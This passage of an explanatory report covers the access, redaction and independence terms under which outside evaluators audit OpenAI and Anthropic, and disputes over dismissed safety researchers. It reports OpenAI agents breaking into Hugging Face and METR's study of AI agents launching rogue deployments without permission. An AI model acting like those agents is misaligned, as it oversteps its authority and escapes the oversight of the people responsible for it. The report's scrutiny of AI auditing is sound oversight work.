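This rule is reasonable, because engineers misremember things and Apollo could harm OpenAI by publishing a rumour. OpenAI also had legal worries. California sued the company in the week it announced the agreements, and the state's attorney general said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. A careless remark in a published assessment might help the state's lawyers.

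The rule mainly blocks facts that exist only in people's memories. Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. That gives OpenAI some reason to confirm true but embarrassing facts, because readers may suspect something worse if it refuses. But readers will find a refusal hard to interpret if Apollo can't say what the employee claimed.

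### METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. In the first phase, METR will look for unwanted behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample the run's checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and logs from the monitoring systems. Within these limits, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would test the monitoring.

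OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones. METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Limiting METR to one run protects the methods used in OpenAI's other projects, but prevents METR from finding out whether a problem began in an earlier run or whether the same training method produces it at a smaller scale.

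Goodfire, an AI research lab that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help find faults and correct unwanted behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish findings along the way. Mowshowitz thinks this seems a lot like contract work. The description fits, because a team that helps fix a model is partly judging its own repairs when it reports on the result. Mother Jones considered Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, and they give little idea of what OpenAI might withhold.

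### The terms side by side

The table leaves out Faculty because Anthropic has not announced Faculty's terms in enough detail to compare. A dash means the term does not appear in the accounts above.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's risk teams | One chapter of a risk report | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to four claims | Checkpoints, task records and monitoring logs from one run | Models' internals during training |
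| **Exclusions** | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | Anything beyond the narrow scope | Any additional access that OpenAI refuses | Material withheld for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Other training runs, in the first phase | — |
| **Staff vetting** | — | — | OpenAI approves each evaluator | OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may question | — | — |
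| **Payment** | None | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | — | None | — |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories, agreed beforehand | Approval right covers the whole report | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| **Publication** | No veto by Anthropic | Needs Anthropic's approval | No results on internal-only models | Two reports; employees' statements need separate proof or an attestation | After redaction | Findings as the work progresses |
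| **Escalation** | METR can criticise redactions publicly | — | Executives, then the Safety and Security Committee | Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused an attestation | — | — |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics soon pointed out that these terms were not what Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also complained that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

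Access to Slack is a good test of what "employee-like" means, because ordinary employees use it all day. That access would expose a lot of information unrelated to safety, such as product plans and gossip about colleagues. But people often write things in chat that never reach a formal report. OpenAI could avoid most of the risk by letting evaluators search Slack in a clean room.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently dismissed him and two other safety employees. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge and presented the agreements as meeting the company's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

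OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI plans to follow Transluce's pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, though the two have not settled the details.

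The lack of standards is a reason to start cautiously, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access without qualification. Anthropic had given six outsiders roughly that level of access a month before OpenAI's announcement, which makes it harder to argue that such access is impractical. Anthropic looks less generous beyond METR, however, since SecureBio, unlike Transluce, needs permission to publish at all.

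### Google, Meta and xAI

The other leading American developers don't appear to have published terms for embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said of Amodei's plan that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Google and Meta have some experience of giving outsiders deep access, as both took part in a METR assessment that covered only the month from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

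Elon Musk's company xAI did not participate. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reports that Musk responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right" but did not explicitly commit xAI to embedded evaluators. He suggested that AI companies review one another's models instead. Reviewers from a rival would have the expertise and computing power to review models well, but they would also be best able to use any secrets they saw.

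## What happens to an audit's credibility when its evidence is redacted?

Three weeks after Anthropic agreed to limit its redactions of METR's embedded work to narrow categories, METR published an assessment carried out under terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish reproduced by ETV Bharat. The broader terms allowed redactions but didn't require them, so Anthropic could still have kept to the narrower categories.

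### The November assessment

METR's study of the speedup at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on it, which comes to roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. The team held about 15 interviews, saw the internal data described earlier, received forecasts for a future model, and met frequently with two Anthropic employees whom METR believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring the speedup.

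METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by Epoch AI. It combines scores from many tests into one number, so that models given different tests can be compared. METR used this index to estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

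That interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The result depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the older scores were misleading and the true earlier rate was 13 points, the ratio would be only about 1.5. METR gives an unusually slow early period as one reason its estimate could be too high. The estimate could be too low if METR underweighted signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

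METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

This simple calculation shows that a doubling of the overall pace doesn't necessarily mean that AI doubled it.

### What Anthropic removed

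METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table below compares these with what METR published on the same subjects.

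| Subject | What METR could publish | What it could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | The AECI estimate and its interval | Key intermediate measures |
| Better methods | Its confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Bottlenecks | It saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months | The details of each bottleneck |
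| Future models | It had seen Anthropic's forecasts | The details of the forecasts |

The missing details about bottlenecks are especially important. A *bottleneck* is a shortage, such as too few chips for experiments, that would stop progress from accelerating further. thezvi quotes METR as saying that it was not confident in its conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. A reader can't tell what changed METR's mind, or whether the same information would have changed another expert's.

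Redaction also left readers with a poor selection of the evidence. They can still read about informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. However, the company's progress had only doubled. This may be because writing code faster doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week to run, but METR itself warned that the employees' reports were hard to interpret.

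In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that similar evidence, from an employee survey, revealed little about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how Anthropic framed it. METR also judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, readers could therefore see a kind of evidence that METR had considered weak in May, but not most of the evidence that had persuaded METR.

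Evidence can also go missing before anyone drafts a report. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. If METR hadn't disclosed the change, readers would not have known about the planned check.

### Does Anthropic's defence hold up?

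McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He warned about giving rivals a roadmap, called the causes of the speedup commercially sensitive, and argued that faster rivals would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

The argument about other developers is convincing for detailed evidence on causes. Suppose a rival can't decide whether to spend $100 million on better training data or on chips for experiments. If it learned that Anthropic had tried both and only the data had helped, it could avoid wasting the money on chips. The same information would help several companies at once, and Anthropic couldn't take it back.

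The argument is weaker for summary figures. METR had already told Anthropic's rivals that the pace had probably doubled, that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and that it had seen no evidence of a major bottleneck. Rivals would learn something more from a rounded estimate of algorithmic progress, but not how to achieve that progress. The estimate would be much more useful to readers trying to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

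Anthropic's commercial interests are also hard to separate from its safety reasons for redacting, because the company was about to sell shares to the public. Details of a bottleneck could worry investors, while a forecast of rapid progress could encourage them. Outsiders can't tell whether investors' possible reactions affected the redactions.

Anthropic allowed METR to publish an alarming conclusion and to state that Anthropic's own August report had understated the acceleration, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it was hiding bad news. A company that only wanted to protect its reputation would probably have tried to remove both. But since Anthropic could allow this much candour about the conclusions, its redactions may have been broader than they needed to be.

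Anthropic's reasons apply only to readers who might pass the information to a rival. They don't explain why a few outsiders, bound to secrecy, couldn't read the full report and say whether they agreed with METR.

### How much readers have to trust METR

METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Team members disagreed, though most of those who worked on the assessment came to believe the pace had roughly doubled.

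A reader's opinion of METR therefore makes a large difference. Suppose someone thinks before reading the report that there is a 30 per cent chance that the pace has doubled. They also think METR would report a doubling 80 per cent of the time if it had happened and 20 per cent of the time if it hadn't. After reading METR's conclusion, they should put the chance at

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63 per cent

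If the reader trusts METR more and replaces 80 and 20 per cent with 95 and 5, the answer rises to 89 per cent. With 60 and 40 per cent, it is only 39 per cent. The reader could not settle the matter by examining the evidence, as they could with an ordinary scientific paper.

One reason to trust METR here is that, according to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but this is weaker support because he works for a company that could benefit from appearing to improve quickly.

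thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR's published ranges don't clearly support it. The confidence interval for the benchmark scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8, while METR's overall judgement allows for anything from about 1.3 to 3. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, since one is statistical and covers only benchmark scores, and the other is a judgement about ability on well-specified tasks. Still, seeing the hidden evidence did not leave METR with a narrower range than the benchmark scores alone.

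### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is the clearest test of its editing, because METR read both the public version and a private one. As described earlier, Anthropic told the public that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2, while METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

The private version was less certain. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

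The public statement accurately described the central estimate, but it left out how uncertain Anthropic was, and few readers would guess this from the words "not yet". Suppose the estimate was 1.97, with a standard error of 0.2. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 44 per cent. If the estimate was probably 0.1 too high, the chance would still be about 26 per cent.

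Anthropic's argument that disclosure would help rivals doesn't work well here. The sentence in the private version names no method, dataset or bottleneck, so a rival could learn almost nothing from it about training models. Anthropic could have published that sentence without revealing the causes of the speedup.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The understatement therefore affected the early warning more than the conclusion that immediate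 risk was low.

METR's correction came about 12 weeks after the August report. By then, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, according to thezvi. In a field that changes this quickly, a correction may arrive only after the situation has changed again.

### The Frontier Risk Report and the option to leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined the danger of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

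METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could release, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit some reports for approval.

With this method, the public report has no visible gaps, because METR never wrote the forbidden details into it. This makes the report easier to read, but it can also look more complete than it is. METR's statement that the companies had removed nothing else important depended on its own judgement of what was important. Companies removed some interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR didn't consider those losses serious enough to mention individually.

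Companies could also withdraw silently at any time before they approved the release of their information. Suppose five companies join such a project, each has a 20 per cent chance of receiving an embarrassing result, and any company that receives one leaves. The chance that at least one leaves is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 per cent

If companies with poor results could withdraw silently, readers would see only the companies with good results and might conclude that the whole industry was safe. There is no public sign that any company has withdrawn this way, but a silent withdrawal wouldn't leave one. Even if no company withdrew, an auditor who feared losing one might soften a criticism.

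METR admitted that its need for good relationships with companies influenced its work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided encouraging comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that it said were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak, irrelevant claims is normal editing, but METR had a reason to judge unflattering claims more strictly than flattering ones, and readers can't compare how it treated the two.

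### Late transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in

When METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Unlike a redaction, a missing transcript hides evidence from the investigators as well as from readers, and investigators can't disclose a gap they haven't noticed.

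If an agent replies to a message that isn't in the files, an investigator can notice the gap and ask for the message, but there may be no trace of a conversation that was left out entirely. Finding some gaps therefore doesn't show that the final set of files was complete. It shows that the investigators checked, which is a reason to trust them more than if they had accepted the first set.

Receiving evidence late also leaves less time to revise conclusions. Suppose investigators spend four days reading 80 per cent of the transcripts and form a theory about why the agents acted as they did. If the remaining 20 per cent arrive on the fifth day, the investigators may look mainly for evidence for or against that theory and miss a different explanation. They could reduce this problem by publishing the date on which they received each major set of records, which would reveal little about the records'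 contents.

On 28 July, before this investigation finished, METR published a post on the questions that outside investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings (METR, *Updates*). The investigation's report, whose title begins "Brief independent investigation", is dated 26 August (METR, *Featured Research*). Readers could compare what the investigators managed to do with the standard set out in July, which is harder when an auditor sets out its standards only after seeing the evidence.

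METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate on 30 September. Senators can ask follow-up questions, but Painter could answer only from evidence the investigators had obtained and their agreement allowed them to share.

### Better redaction statements

Auditors can make a redacted report more informative without revealing more secrets. Under METR's principles of 14 October, evaluators should disclose redactions and limits on their access. In November, METR used its right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. METR also distinguished between publishing conclusions and publishing enough evidence for readers to reach their own, and said that the November report did not provide enough evidence for that.

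Private interviews, another of the October principles, would give readers more reason to believe that employees could contradict their managers. Prompt publication, also one of the principles, would make it more likely that the findings still described the company's current models. METR published the November assessment a week after its work at Anthropic ended, so delay was a much smaller problem than the redactions.

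METR's statements about redactions have become more informative over time. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed three kinds of redaction in a LessWrong comment: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none had affected the conclusions. Readers could infer that METR had published roughly the evidence it relied on, but in November 2026 METR told them that this was no longer true.

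A report without redactions can also mislead readers. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR noted that the report had no specific redactions for it to comment on but relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and survey results. Anthropic had summarised this evidence instead of blacking it out. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details, so readers did not learn whether the omissions were justified.

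An auditor could also give two estimates, one based only on the public evidence and the other on everything it saw. If both were close to 2, readers would know that the hidden evidence had mainly affected the auditor's confidence. If the first was 1.4 and the second was 2, they would know that most of the case was hidden. A rounded difference between the estimates would be much less useful to a rival than the underlying measures, though a developer might still object that it reveals something about the hidden evidence.

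The auditor could also publish how many of its staff held each opinion, instead of writing "most", which could mean six people out of ten or nine out of ten. Readers would then know how divided the people who saw the evidence were, without rivals learning anything about Anthropic's methods.

### Showing the full report to a board or government

A developer could give the complete report to people who have the power to act on it. OpenAI has promised to do this with Transluce's findings, so readers can infer that somebody outside the team under review will see the evidence. They would still need a public statement from the oversight committee to know whether it agrees with the auditor.

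Anthropic could let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, read METR's full assessment. The trustees could then publish one sentence on whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions. This would give readers a second opinion without giving rivals any details, although the trust is still part of the company's governance. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

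A government would be more independent of the developer. thezvi wants the US Congress to read METR's full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If members of both parties read the report and agreed that METR's conclusion was reasonable, the public would have good reason to believe it. If the government read the report and said nothing, people could conclude either that officials had found nothing alarming or that they wanted to protect a successful American company.

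The report is also more likely to leak if more people read it. A developer could limit this risk by having officials read the report in a clean room at the company. But the officials would need technical advisers, because few politicians could judge whether an estimate of algorithmic progress was sound.

### An arbiter for disputed redactions

An independent arbiter could decide whether each redaction fell within the categories the auditor and developer had agreed on. The developer would explain why it wanted to remove a passage, the auditor would explain why readers needed it, and the arbiter would examine the original text. If the arbiter rejected a redaction, the passage would stay in the report.

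The arbiter could check a random sample of the redactions instead of all of them. Suppose a developer makes 100 redactions and the arbiter examines 20. If 13 of the 100 were unjustified, the chance that all 20 would pass is about 4 per cent. Readers told that all 20 had passed could be fairly confident that fewer than 13 of the 100 were unjustified. They still wouldn't know how important any unjustified ones were, so the auditor should be able to send the most important redactions directly to the arbiter.

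An arbiter needs a clear rule to apply. Under the November terms, an arbiter would have approved almost every redaction. An arbiter would be much more useful under the October agreement for embedded evaluators, because the agreement's narrow categories would let the arbiter reject redactions that were merely convenient. A developer that expected a review would probably also request fewer such redactions.

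### Publishing the evidence later

Some information needs to stay secret for only a few months, so a developer and an auditor could agree to publish it later. For example, they could publish an unreleased model's score when the model goes on sale, and a summary of old bottlenecks after a year. The developer could ask an arbiter for an extension if a method was still valuable. Readers could then check whether the auditor's original judgement was reasonable, which would help them decide how much to trust its next report.

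The auditor could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report the same day as the redacted version, so that nobody could change the full report unnoticed before its release. An auditor that knows people will eventually see the evidence has a stronger reason not to exaggerate or soften its conclusions.

Releasing redacted evidence later works poorly for urgent decisions. If Anthropic continued to improve its models at METR's estimated rate of 1.9 times the old pace, a one-year delay would cover almost two years of progress at the old pace. A government deciding in November 2026 whether to limit AI research would still have to rely on METR's judgement or obtain the full report.

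## How do auditors stay independent of the companies whose secrets they keep?

When a report hides most of its evidence, readers need to know whether the auditor had reasons to please the company. The most familiar reason is money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many auditors are small enough to need fees from the companies they examine, and that one company may supply most of an auditor's work. Auditors' staff who came from an AI company may still own shares in it, because they often can't sell them for some time. Others may hope the company they audit will hire them later. KPMG, for example, hired a man who had helped inspect it.

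An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company might write an honest report but choose the milder of two defensible words. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing showing that such incentives systematically biased auditors' findings in management's favour. Their extreme case is Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

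Free computing is harder to classify. An auditor gains little from testing a developer's model without charge, since the tests exist only for the audit. But if the developer also lets the auditor use its models for everyday programming, the auditor avoids an expense that it would have to cover if the relationship ended. METR receives both kinds of help, using free tokens from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering.

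### Access that the developer can withdraw

An auditor that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access. Publicly traded companies must have an auditor, and an accounting firm that loses one as a client can approach many others. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and they mostly choose who audits them. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Brundage said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

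Confidentiality makes the threat of losing access more powerful. Suppose an auditor bluntly criticises a developer's monitoring. Next time, the developer offers fewer models, a shorter visit and less detailed documents, citing security. To show that the cuts were unreasonable, the auditor would have to describe what it saw before, which its contract may forbid. Unlike a journalist banned from a company's offices, an auditor that loses access may still be barred from publishing what it knows.

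The public would also struggle to notice if a company punished an auditor. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each of its four evaluators. Different jobs need different terms, but the variation makes it hard to tell whether an evaluator has a narrow assignment because of the job or as a penalty.

Developers could end up with mostly lenient auditors even if no auditor ever softened a word. Suppose five strict auditors and five lenient ones have access at first. Each year, a strict auditor has a 30 per cent chance of losing it, and a lenient one has a 5 per cent chance. After four years, the expected numbers remaining are

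strict: 5 × 0.7^4 ≈ 1.2

lenient: 5 × 0.95^4 ≈ 4.1

More than three-quarters of the remaining auditors would be lenient.

METR's experience suggests the effect is weaker than this in practice. It criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave it employee-level access in October. OpenAI chose METR as an evaluator after METR helped write the report on the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that wants people to believe its audits has a reason to invite a known critic. But METR is prominent enough that dropping it would make news, and a newer auditor wouldn't have that protection. Even METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships influenced its report on four developers, any of which could have left the project silently.

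### Who pays the auditors?

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and its tax filing shows total contributions of $13.6 million for 2024 (CNBC, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. Still, a non-profit with that much money and fewer than 50 full-time staff can risk offending a developer, at least financially.

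METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to removing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies this test to METR and the other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if charities with similar ties to oil funded the inspectors of BP and Shell.

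Readers might reasonably be suspicious in that case, but a donor can't cut off METR's access to a model, and METR has many donors, so no single one obviously controls it. The donors' views could also bias findings in the opposite direction, because much of the money in this field comes from people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an auditor might expect alarming results to please them.

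FAR.AI, a research non-profit, charges developers market rates where practical, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. It does this to avoid subsidising private companies. If donors pay for an audit that a rich developer could easily afford, they have less to spend on work that nobody else would fund. But a non-profit that charges developers fees can come to depend on that income.

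Transluce is also working at OpenAI unpaid, while Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. According to CNBC, Anthropic explained that the work was important and urgent, and that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Its investors will presumably want its sales to grow, but that needn't make it dependent on any one developer. A firm can afford to lose one of 50 clients that each supply 2 per cent of its income, but not a developer that supplies 60 per cent.

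### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for evaluators. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest.

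Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. Readers will be able to see the limits on Transluce's access and publications, but disclosing the limits won't remove them.

The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who resigned from the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman reports that METR recorded "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic even though one evaluator had been in talks with the company about a job. He takes this from METR's own disclosures, but a reader who looked only at the checklist answer would not have known about the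 talks.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, though the evaluator must disclose any shares that the competitor owns. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's evaluators. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but if Anthropic still owns the shares, it could gain from a report that embarrassed OpenAI.

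Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address evaluators' hope of future access either. A disclosure form does little to help with this, because nearly every evaluator would have to disclose the same hope.

### What the researchers' letter demands

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in a public letter dated 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed an early version, and the total later passed 200. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also the heads of several AI evaluation organisations, which would benefit from more demand for their work.

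The letter predates the October and November agreements, some of which come close to meeting its demands, while others fall well short.

| What the letter demands | Comes closest | Falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Access equal to that of senior staff who do similar risk assessments, except for the data of customers and other third parties | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI, with selected models and documents |
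| Full editorial control, with time-limited redactions only for intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security and public safety | METR at Anthropic, with narrow categories agreed beforehand | SecureBio at Anthropic, which needs approval to publish |
| Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI, limited to authorised employees |
| Unfiltered communication with the company's board or oversight bodies | Transluce at OpenAI | — |
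| No other significant business with the developer | METR | Faculty, through its parent company Accenture |
| Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | METR, for funding only | Transluce at OpenAI, whose published terms mention no protection from lawsuits |

The demand about retaliation is the oldest. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that at an October 2024 workshop, the researcher Deb Raji named the lack of protection as one of the main barriers for AI auditors. Earlier that year, more than 200 researchers had signed a separate letter because people who tested public models without permission feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* describes their proposed "safe harbor"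 for responsible testing.

A ban on retaliation is hard to enforce against a developer that just doesn't renew the auditor's agreement. A longer contract would help more. If an auditor had guaranteed access for three years, and the developer could end it early only by proving a breach to someone independent, the auditor could publish a harsh report in the first year without risking its access in the second.

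### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Auditors also depend on what a developer's employees dare to tell them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

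OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The statement, reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't explain what the breach was.

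Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

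Balesni's account is similar. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI was suggesting he had leaked intellectual property, and said he never had.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three, that they worked on safety, and that OpenAI accused them of mishandling information. They disagree about whether the alleged mishandling was the real reason for the dismissals. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might answer an auditor's question in good faith with a document the company hadn't cleared, and a manager who already disliked the employee's warnings might treat the mistake more severely. thezvi reports that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, but those outsiders hadn't seen the evidence either.

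Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. In November, OpenAI instead announced METR as one of its evaluators, though in a narrower role than METR had proposed.

The effect on other employees may have lasted longer. According to CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is his account, but the fear is understandable even if the dismissal was justified, because employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe.

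Auditors can learn much less when employees are afraid to talk to them. Suppose five employees know about a failure, and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of telling the auditor. The chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent.

### A protected channel to auditors

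Some laws protect whistleblowers, but they may not cover an engineer who answers an auditor's question, because the engineer may not be reporting anything illegal. A developer could close part of this gap with a written rule against punishing anyone for giving an auditor honest information within the scope of the audit. The risk to the developer is limited because the auditor has already agreed to keep its secrets.

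Such a rule can't cover everything. An engineer who knows that a monitor was off for a week should be free to say so, but needn't hand over the monitor's source code. The auditor can use the engineer's statement to request the code formally, and the developer can then decide how to show it safely. Employees also shouldn't have to guess which auditors may hear what. The six METR evaluators embedded at Anthropic can't share what they learn with the rest of METR, so an employee who told the same fact to another METR researcher could break a reasonable rule.

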